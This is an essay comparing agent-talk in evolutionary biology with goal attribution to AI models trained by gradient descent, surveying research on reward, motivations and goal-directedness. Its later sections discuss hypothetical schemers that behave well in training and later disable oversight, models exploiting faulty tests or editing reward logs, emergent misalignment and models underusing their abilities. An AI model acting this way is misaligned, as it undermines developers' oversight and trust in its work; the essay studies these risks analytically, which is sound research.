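Finally, Veit argues that talk of agents revives essentialism, the old habit of looking for something fixed beneath the variety of living things. He relies on Godfrey-Smith's criticism of Richard Dawkins, who popularized the idea of selfish genes. Dawkins held that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, units that copy themselves accurately enough to last, as copies, for a very long time. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dawkins needed replicators because he was describing evolution as the pursuit of goals, and only something that lasts for thousands of generations can pursue a goal for that long.

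Evolution does not require anything to make exact copies of itself. Suppose tall parents tend to have tall children, although nothing in the parents is copied exactly. If the parents are on average 4 centimetres taller than the population they come from, and their children inherit half of that difference, the next generation will be on average 2 centimetres taller. The population will have evolved, even though every individual in the new generation is unique.

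This is the strongest of Veit's cases, because Dawkins, a leading biologist, did claim that evolution needs faithful replicators, and his mistake is the kind we would expect thinking in terms of agents to cause. But Godfrey-Smith is guessing at how Dawkins came to believe it. Queller says he uses agents in his thinking all the time, yet he accepts that evolution could happen without faithful replicators, so the habit at most makes this mistake tempting.

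Veit draws a stronger conclusion from his cases as a whole. He says that when talk of agents works, biologists have already identified what selection is acting on, and it is unclear what such talk adds beyond a neat summary. The history of sex-ratio research suggests otherwise, since Trivers and Hare worked out which sex ratio queens and workers would each prefer before they examined the young of slave-making ants.

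### Stories without tests

Gould and Lewontin's 1979 attack on adaptationism was broader than Godfrey-Smith's. They complained that biologists divided organisms into traits, thought of an advantage for each, and accepted the explanation because it was plausible. If the evidence went against one advantage, they said, biologists thought of another and seldom asked whether selection had favoured the trait at all. The paper's title refers to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on arches. Mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces to hold them.

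One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was an experiment on mountain bluebirds by David Barash. While the male of a pair was away, Barash put a stuffed male near the nest, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the stuffed male and their mates the first time, but much less so later. Barash's explanation was that a male has more to lose from a rival before his mate has laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless, and that Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

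Gould and Lewontin's opponents have two main replies. Dennett admits that some biologists have defended hypotheses only because they were plausible, but he thinks much of the progress in evolutionary biology consists in testing such bold guesses. He also complains that nobody accuses biologists of telling stories when they propose that genes moved between species billions of years ago, yet critics demand far more evidence for hypotheses about human evolution.

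The other reply, from Gardner, is that biologists can test predictions about how a trait varies without assuming that the trait is at its optimum, or even that it is an adaptation. For example, the prediction that wasps lay a larger proportion of sons on crowded patches can be correct even if no wasp lays exactly the best proportion.

Gardner's reply works for research of that kind, where a comparison could easily have come out the other way. It doesn't help Barash, who made a prediction but didn't rule out an obvious alternative. Biologists can also tell untested stories without mentioning agents. "Selection favoured aggression before laying" is no better tested than "the male wants to protect his paternity". Talk of agents may still make the problem worse. Godfrey-Smith worried that people swap one agenda for another, as biologists could easily have done with the sex ratios of ants.

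### Does common use show that agents are useful?

Okasha wrote in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* that treating things as if they had attributes they lack is not generally a good strategy in science. Gardner thinks scientists do this constantly. For example, biologists who study cycles in rabbit numbers often treat the population as a complex number, although no rabbit corresponds to the imaginary part and the real part can include fractions of a rabbit. In his view, a concept is justified by its usefulness, and the concept of an agent helps biologists form hypotheses and derive testable predictions. He adds that many logical problems that defeat most people become easy when restated in terms of agents with goals.

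According to Veit, Okasha's *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019) argued that the popularity of talk of agents among biologists doesn't show that it is useful, if there are good reasons to think it is almost addictive. Physicians bled their patients for centuries, and most would have said it worked. In his review of Okasha's book, Veit sides with Okasha and points out that Gardner presents his own case as the scientific one but relies heavily on Fisher's theorem, a mathematical result that can't show that talk of agents has improved anyone's research.

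Okasha is right that the number of biologists who talk about agents is not evidence for the practice, but Gardner's main claim is about prediction. The two agree on that more than their tone suggests, since Okasha also wrote that the ultimate justification for treating organisms as agents is empirical. The successes with sex ratios therefore support Gardner's side. They are evidence that the method can work, but not yet that it works better than asking Godfrey-Smith's plainer question about what would happen to a new mutation. A fair comparison would have to include the hypotheses that failed, many of which biologists probably never published.

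Gardner and Okasha disagree about what to say when two choices of agent lead to the same prediction. In a group of genetically identical animals, whatever is best for the group is also best for each member's inclusive fitness, so Gardner concludes that biologists may treat either the group or the individual as the agent. Similarly, he says we can see a white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium as maximizing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. Okasha distinguishes a herd of fast deer from a fast herd. He thinks that unless there is something social about how the deer run, their speed is an adaptation of the individuals rather than the herd, even if the deer are clones.

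The choice doesn't affect how fast we should expect cloned deer to run, so by Gardner's standard there is nothing to settle. It does matter if the deer are unrelated, because a deer that pursued the herd's interest might slow down to distract a wolf from the others, while one that pursued its own would keep running. Gardner accepts this, and holds that biologists may treat a group as an agent only where selection within the group is absent or negligible.

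## Do the biological conditions hold for models trained by gradient descent?

People who work on AI also explain behaviour by goals. They may say that a chatbot flatters its users because it wants their approval. Like the sentence about swallows wanting to escape the cold, this could be shorthand for the historical claim that training strengthened flattery because flattering answers scored well. Whether the shorthand is as safe for AI models as for organisms depends on how training works.

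### How training changes a model

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are, and reduce it by gradient descent. This method calculates how much a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

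Suppose a tiny model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts that the output will be θ times the input. If θ is 0.5 and the input is 2, it predicts 1. The correct output is 3, so the squared error, which serves as the loss, is 4. The slope of the loss is

2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

which means that the loss falls as θ rises. With a step size of 0.05, the new value is

0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9

The model now predicts 1.8, and the loss has fallen to 1.44.

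Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text, and its loss is low when it gave a high probability to the one that came next. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and updates to the model make highly rewarded ones more likely in similar situations. The loss or reward is the trained objective, which is distinct from any goal the model may have.

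### Is training a better designer than selection?

Natural selection is a poor designer partly because it can lower a population's mean fitness, as it did when defectors replaced cooperators. Gradient descent on a fixed loss is more reliable, because a small enough step always lowers the loss unless the slope is zero. A larger step can raise the loss. With a step size of 0.3, θ would have jumped to 2.9 and the loss would have risen to 7.84. In practice, developers also estimate the slope from a sample of the data, so a single step can raise the loss on the rest.

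Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows how much the two processes have in common. He starts from the equation that Grafen used for selection and arrives at a general form for one step of change:

Δθ = **M****f** + **b** + ξ

Here **f** is a force, usually the slope of performance, and **M** is a "metric" that determines how far a given force moves each parameter or trait. The term **b** covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. For a single trait under selection, the force is the slope of relative fitness on the trait, and the metric is the trait's variance. If beak length has a variance of 2 and each extra millimetre adds 0.2 to relative fitness, selection lengthens the average beak by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 millimetres. In the tiny model, the metric is the step size and the force is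 the downhill slope, so θ rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

Frank describes his law as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function. That a process fits the law is therefore no evidence that the process produces agents. The law is more useful for locating differences between training and selection.

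One difference between natural selection and gradient descent is the metric, which determines how a gradient translates into change. Selection can move a population only where its members vary, and sexual reproduction may break up the best combination of genes, as it does with the sickle-cell allele. Gradient descent can move any parameter that affects the loss, developers choose the step size, and the next version of the model inherits every parameter value exactly.

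The two cases also differ in what counts as performance. As defectors spread, they made the environment worse for everyone, and this loss outweighed the gain from selection. When a model learns from a fixed collection of text, its improvement doesn't make the text harder to predict, so no such loss offsets the gain.

Training also has real designers, who choose the data and the loss. But gradient descent has no more foresight than selection. It follows the slope of the loss at the model's current parameters, and can't raise the loss temporarily to reach a better design later.

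The comparison becomes less favourable to training when the model's behaviour affects what it learns from. In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards only for actions it tries. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a certain trick on each attempt, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of trying it in 10,000 attempts, however large the reward. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best behaviour, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, points out that their conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, a learner would have to cross the world to take any drug that was rewarding enough. Real learners don't try every action, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

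Training can lower the score it is supposed to raise. Suppose two models play the same game as the cooperators and defectors, and each learns from its own points. Each update would raise a model's score if the other model stayed the same, but together the updates push both models towards defection, and each ends up with fewer points than if both had cooperated. So it is reasonable to say that training "looks for" a low loss on fixed data, but riskier to describe training this way when models learn from one another or from their own actions.

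### Do the parts of a model serve one goal?

Each parameter has a fixed place in the network and goes into the next version whatever its effect in the last one, so parameters do not compete for transmission as the fly's SR chromosome does. Gradient descent also adjusts them all to reduce the same loss. During a single stage of training, a model therefore comes closer than a fly to meeting Okasha's condition of unity of purpose.

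This claim is about the training signal, though, which may combine more than one measure. Developers might reward a code-writing model for the number of tests its program passes, plus a quality score from a second model. Suppose that raising one parameter slightly would add 3 points to the test score and subtract 2 from the quality score. Training will raise the parameter because the total increases by 1, even though the quality score falls.

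The total reward is still a single objective, much as a fetus can take the amount of food that is best for it when the genes from its two parents balance. But the model need not learn to pursue the total. It might instead learn two goals from that single signal, doing whatever passes the tests where there are tests and pleasing the judge everywhere else.

Successive stages of training can also favor different parameter values. Suppose pretraining leaves a parameter at 1, the best value for predicting text, while the best value for reinforcement learning is 3. If each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap and training stops after five updates, the parameter will end at about 2.34, which is best for neither stage. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) think that pretraining still substantially influences how language models behave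 after reinforcement learning.

Developers' checks add a further pressure. A habit of exploiting faulty tests may earn more reward during training, but developers who notice it may retrain the model or decide not to release it. Different stages favoured different behaviour, and the later ones did not completely undo the earlier ones. This explains the resulting mixture of habits without the need to identify a selfish parameter.

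### Does a model trained on reward want reward?

Reward can explain why training strengthened a behaviour without being what the model aims at, just as a begging chick may feel only hunger.

The distinction became prominent in machine learning with a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used "mesa-optimizer" to mean a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. This objective might differ from the training objective, and the difference might not show until the model met new conditions.

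Three years later, Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Thoughts about the button didn't lead to the action, so the press doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may avoid pressing it, because pressing it could make the robot care about the button and put less rubbish in the bin.

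Turner argues that training's selection for agents that get a lot of reward does not imply that it will produce agents that want reward. By the same reasoning, evolution's selection for inclusive fitness would have produced organisms that try to maximize it, and it did not. He adds that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a place marked by the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the place and seeking red things equally.

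This is Fodor's puzzle about frogs and flies in another setting. Reward corresponds to offspring, reaching the place corresponds to getting food, and redness corresponds to the fly's colour. As with the frog, we can say that the behaviour's function is to reach the place, because the developers rewarded that and not redness. But we can't infer from the function which of the three the agent seeks. Developers have an advantage over biologists studying ancestral frogs, because they can move the red object and run the training again.

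Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. It assumes the agent has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model may have read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner noted that pretraining would change the starting point in ways he had not yet analysed. He also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent trained agents may do so to a lesser extent. His essay shows that wanting reward doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't establish how often trained agents come to want reward.

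The word "reward" may encourage people to treat the two as the same. De Font Reaulx describes a similar problem in using reinforcement learning to model people and other animals. Reward is supposed to be a simple signal that updates behaviour and also what the agent is trying to achieve. It isn't obvious that one thing can be both.

### The behavioral selection model

If reward doesn't determine a model's motives, we can still ask which motives training would tend to strengthen. To do this, Mallen and Shlegeris treat a model's decisions as the joint result of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the model does. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it, and training can increase or reduce this influence. Cognitive patterns therefore resemble genes more than parameters do, since one pattern can gain influence while another loses it.

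A motivation, in their sense, is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a certain outcome. Like Dennett, they use the term to predict behaviour, and do not claim that anyone would find a separate part of the network corresponding to it. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a diagram of how the model's actions affect its training. For the coding model, actions affect the tests and the judge's score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines which patterns still have influence when people put the model to use.
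2. Choose a possible motivation and find what it aims at on the diagram.
3. Ask whether a model pursuing that aim would cause training to strengthen the motivation.

Mallen and Shlegeris call a motivation "fit" to the extent that it causes its own strengthening. This differs from biological fitness because nothing has offspring. Suppose a model is motivated to get a high number in the log file where rewards are recorded. If it can edit the file, it will, and training will not strengthen the motivation because the edit doesn't change the reward that determines the updates. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the recorded number and the real reward. The same motivation can therefore be fit or unfit depending on what the model can do.

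They identify three kinds of motivation that would be as fit as possible under their simple diagram:

- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as their own influence on the model's later behaviour.
- Schemers want some long-term outcome, and behave well in training because they need influence later in order to bring it about.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, that together earn as much reward as possible.

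Training may not favour the motivation the developers intended. Suppose that 3 of 100 tests reject correct programs. A model motivated to write correct code passes 97, while one motivated to pass tests can pass all 100, so training favours the second motivation.

All three kinds lead to the same behaviour in training if the model is competent enough, so we can't tell from its training record which it has. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the difference still matters. Once the model is in use, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge might continue much as before. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that developers could offer a model a reward for doing something harmful. A model that wanted reward would accept, even if it knew developers would then try to remove this tendency, whereas one that wanted to keep its influence would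 refuse.

To judge which kind is most likely, Mallen and Shlegeris have to add assumptions about what neural networks learn easily. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than many special ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. Kludges may be faster because they don't require computing how each action leads to reward. Schemers could have any of a vast number of long-term goals, so training might be more likely to find one of them. A commenter on their post objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without evidence about which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, and resembles the complaint that Grafen's links could not show that a population would reach the best phenotype.

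Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect real models to have motivations with maximum fitness. They think many current models finish training without ever trying certain kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward. For example, a model might be penalized for a crude trick early on and then never try a subtler version that would have worked. They concede that their method won't help much if the outcome of training often depends on its early steps in this way.

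According to the follow-up post, another omission is that a model may change its motives by reflecting on them, and this might turn out to matter most. The post adds that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection on our ancestors, and predicts something similar in AI models once they can learn and share information while in use. The diagram would then have to include what models pass on to one another as well as what developers reward.

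### How much does human evolution tell us about training?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw on human evolution to argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* summarizes their argument as saying that evolution optimized people purely for reproduction, yet people happily use condoms, so we shouldn't expect training to give language models the goals we train them for. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on parables and analogies where it needs evidence.

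Pope (2023) had already argued against the analogy in detail in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when AI systems rapidly become much more capable in many areas and existing methods of controlling their goals stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly human abilities grew once cultural development sped up.

Pope replies that evolution shapes how a brain learns, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. Before culture, everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope thinks this explains the sudden growth in human abilities,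 and that AI developers have no similar untapped source of learning to exploit.

Pope makes a related objection to the argument about condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares treat people as systems that evolution trained on the savannah and that now behave differently in cities. But a person in a city has a brain that learned its values there. In Pope's view, ancestral and modern people are the results of different training runs, so the differences between them are weak evidence about what one trained model will do when its surroundings change. Gradient descent also directly adjusts the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, whereas genes affect what people want only by shaping the growth of a brain that then keeps learning.

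*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* makes two main points. First, if people had turned out to care most about their genetic fitness, that would surely have made us more confident that training instils the intended goals, so the fact that they don't should make us less confident. Second, if people's values depend on the details of what each brain learned, that is not very reassuring, because developers keep training new and more capable models on new data with new methods.

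The reply is right that human evolution is some evidence that training tends to instil the wrong goals, but Pope may be right that this evidence is weak. Suppose that, with learning on two levels, a mismatch between fitness and human values is 95 per cent likely if training in general tends to instil the wrong goals, and 90 per cent likely if it doesn't. Seeing the mismatch then multiplies the odds that training has this tendency by only 95/90, or about 1.06. The evidence would be much stronger if one-level training were also likely to produce such a mismatch, but that is the point in dispute.

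Turner uses evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that pursue it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim, however unusual its mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to forecast what training will do, so their argument depends much more on whether evolution and training work in similar ways.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that people who use the analogy misunderstand fitness, which is about the spread of traits and not the number of DNA molecules. An animal could carry extra copies of its DNA in every cell with little harm, but this would not make it fitter. That is correct, but the problem remains, because people who use contraception to have fewer children also pass on their traits less.

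A more important difference is that early humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not have strengthened a desire for it. Language models learn human concepts during pretraining. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that ideas such as helpfulness and honesty are more likely to shape a model's motives if the model grasps them early, although a model can understand an idea without caring about it. Pretraining also teaches a model about reward, which could make reward easier to want.

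*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests comparing training with breeding instead of natural selection. Like developers, breeders choose which traits to favour and can change their choices after seeing the results. But breeders also get traits they didn't select for. They bred bulldogs for flat faces, and many bulldogs have trouble breathing as a result. If breeding is the better comparison, avoiding unwanted goals depends heavily on how well developers can detect them before building on a model that has them.

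Pope prefers to compare training with how a person's values develop during a lifetime. A commenter on *The evolution argument sucks* agrees that this comparison is closer, because brains and language models both learn by local updates from predictions and rewards. But the commenter thinks experiments on language models are more relevant still. Such experiments can separate a trained objective from the things that usually accompanied it, as psychologists did when they made rats ill after the rats ate sucrose.

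## What has been learned by attributing goals to trained models?

Psychologists found out what rats were pressing a lever for by changing how much the rats wanted the food. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model thousands of times, with exact control over its input. But first they need a way to tell whether attributing a goal to a model predicts its behaviour at all.

### How much does a goal help with prediction?

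Dennett thought the intentional stance was justified when it predicted well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

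1. Write the suspected goal as a utility function, which scores each outcome. Getting the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores −1.
2. Work out how agents with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming that they are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, the probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β × expected utility). An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and a higher β means a more competent agent.
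3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probability this gives to the mouse's choices, and subtract the figure for random guessing.

In symbols, if an agent has *n* possible actions at each decision and takes action *d*,

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln *p*β(*d*) − ln(1/*n*))]

where the sum runs over all its decisions. For the mouse, the best β is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8 for moving towards the cheese, so

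MEG = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options. A mouse that always fled from it would score the same, because β can be negative. A mouse that always turned left would score 0 for cheese, even though its behavior is predictable. Dennett's lectern scores 0 for any goal because it has only one option and ln 1 = 0.

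MEG compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, not with the predictions of a simpler rule. A mouse that only moved towards the stronger smell would also score 0.69 if the smell always came from the cheese. To find out whether "wants cheese" predicts better than "follows the smell", we would have to separate the smell from the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the observed conditions, and that a false goal may predict well there because it usually accompanies the true one.

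The researchers tested the measure on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. Agents that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4 for the intended goal, and agents that did so half the time scored 0.2. For agents that behaved optimally, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal grew from one square to three, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. The score then rose slightly, to 18.9, with four squares. But when an algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed above 32. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had set.

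MacDermott and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to organisms. If a frog's snapping affects its number of offspring only through the food it catches, the snapping will look at least as goal-directed towards food as towards offspring. In such cases, MEG can never be higher for the hypothesis that an animal wants fitness than for the hypothesis that it wants the things that lead to fitness.

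MEG is hard to apply to a chatbot because it can be hard to compute for large systems, and the result depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure how far a language model aims at the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG to the internal states of neural networks. The following year, one of them, Tom Everitt, tested language models with other colleagues. They used a different measure because they thought existing ones, including MEG, did not separate motivation from ability.

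### Do language models try their best?

A clumsy mouse may want cheese as much as an agile one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

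Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices would produce a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of its abilities would produce one of 18 centimetres, and it builds one of 17 centimetres, its score is 2/3.

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the highest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the readings for an 8-centimetre block were typically off by about 0.8 centimetres. Averaging four readings would halve the error. To find out what each model was capable of, Everitt and colleagues also asked it only to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two nearly equal towers, and build them despite distractions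 and actions that sometimes went wrong.

The study covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using their full abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

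The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of. Longer conversations don't seem to be the main reason for the shortfall, since Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation.

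It is less clear that the low scorers lacked motivation. A model that measures each block only once may care little about the tower, or training may have taught it to finish quickly and keep its answers short. Everitt and colleagues point this out and compare the behavior to an animal saving energy. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method should stay useful for longer, since it can show that a model is able to do something but doesn't do it.

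### Do models have consistent preferences?

Everitt and colleagues gave the models a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that models already had. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

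P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

matched the model's choices as closely as possible. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent that random choices would produce. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

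Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The absence of circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) is weak evidence for that, since slime moulds choosing between foods also lack them. The match between the models' preferences and their free answers is better evidence, because the preferences predict something outside the original questions, though only the models' statements about what they would do.

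They also tested for something like inclusive fitness. For outcomes in which the AI was copied, they multiplied how similar the copies were to it by how much the copies benefited, like the *rb* in Hamilton's rule. The resulting scores correlated moderately with the models' utilities. A model could have learned this preference from human stories about machines that want to survive, so the correlation need not mean that models have evolved to spread copies of themselves.

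Other researchers doubt that answers to such questions reveal stable preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the cultural values that surveys find in language models come from the models or from the survey design, and concluded that the surveys have significant limitations. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which researchers reword the same choice, for example by changing how a question about two treatment programmes describes the number of people saved. If the answer changes, the utilities depend on the wording as well as the model.

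Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct for order effects by presenting each pair both ways round and combining the answers. This removes a bias towards the first option from the combined result, but also hides it. A model that always chose the first option would appear to be indifferent between all 500 outcomes, when its choices didn't depend on the outcomes. The preferences they report are therefore averages over different versions of a question, whereas a person using the model sees only one.

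*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes research on whether measured preferences affect what models do. Preferences predicted which donations models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Preferences that change a model's advice but not its effort are a poor basis for predicting what it would do as an agent.

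### Are their mistakes systematic?

An agent pursuing the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask whether models' failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents. They divided errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the correct answer is 10, three models might give these results:

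| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 13** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **7 or 13, equally often** | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| **10 or 16, equally often** | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were again more incoherent, although they were about as accurate on average as those with shorter reasoning.

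Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will be more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

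In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, RobertM objects that this technical meaning of incoherence differs from the ordinary one. The difference matters for attributing goals. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has a large bias because of a false belief, not a wrong goal. A model with the goal of sabotaging a program might break a different part each time to avoid detection. Its behavior would have high variance even though its goal was stable, much as Dennett's stockbroker could place the same order with many different movements.

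*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the conclusion. That seems right for the forecast about future accidents. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what developers wanted, and they say that bias might come to dominate where the two differ. Their result is useful evidence that models are often inconsistent when they make mistakes on hard problems, but people worried about wrong goals are mainly worried about tasks where the training objective doesn't match what developers want.

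### When narrow training has broad effects

Attributing a motive is most useful when it connects behaviours that would otherwise seem unrelated, as Bennett suggested with his unity condition. The best candidate for this use in language models is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes their finding that further training on insecure computer code can make a model broadly misaligned when it answers open questions about power, harm or society. The model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training has not simply removed its safeguards.

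Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. A very small change to the model can be enough. One experiment used a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a table of parameters by adding the products of two short lists of numbers. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, that means learning 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

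Someone who thought the training only taught a habit of writing insecure code would not have predicted the answers about power. "The model has become malicious" fits both the code and the answers, but it would lead us to expect more consistent misalignment than we see. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a question's effect on the model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A new motive alone would not easily explain why the model's earlier state made such a difference.

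Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while becoming less misaligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples of this. The broad change may therefore be difficult to separate from the narrow one, just as a bulldog's breathing trouble is difficult to separate from its flat face. However, they tested only one kind of narrow training.

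### Does a chatbot really want anything?

Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. On this view, a chatbot could want something without being conscious, and experiments like these would be the right way to find out what it wants. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* divides the question into whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. A gap between a model's stated preferences and its behaviour mainly casts doubt on the dispositions. A model might represent how good various outcomes are and still not be disposed to bring about the better ones.

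In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the view that a model is a technology for passing on human text, like a photocopier. They argue that even a model's new sentences could inherit their meaning from the human sentences it learned from. They then raise a problem for this view, which they call the novel reference problem. If a chatbot invents a name for something nobody has named before and keeps using it, there is no earlier human use for the name to inherit its meaning from. An interpretationist could say that the name refers to that thing because the chatbot intends it to.

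Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject this kind of answer. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. An interpretationist would reply that whether a model has them depends on whether attributing them explains what the model does. The two sides' disagreement about language models therefore stems from a disagreement about what an intention is.

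In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn researchers who study scheming against making the same mistakes.

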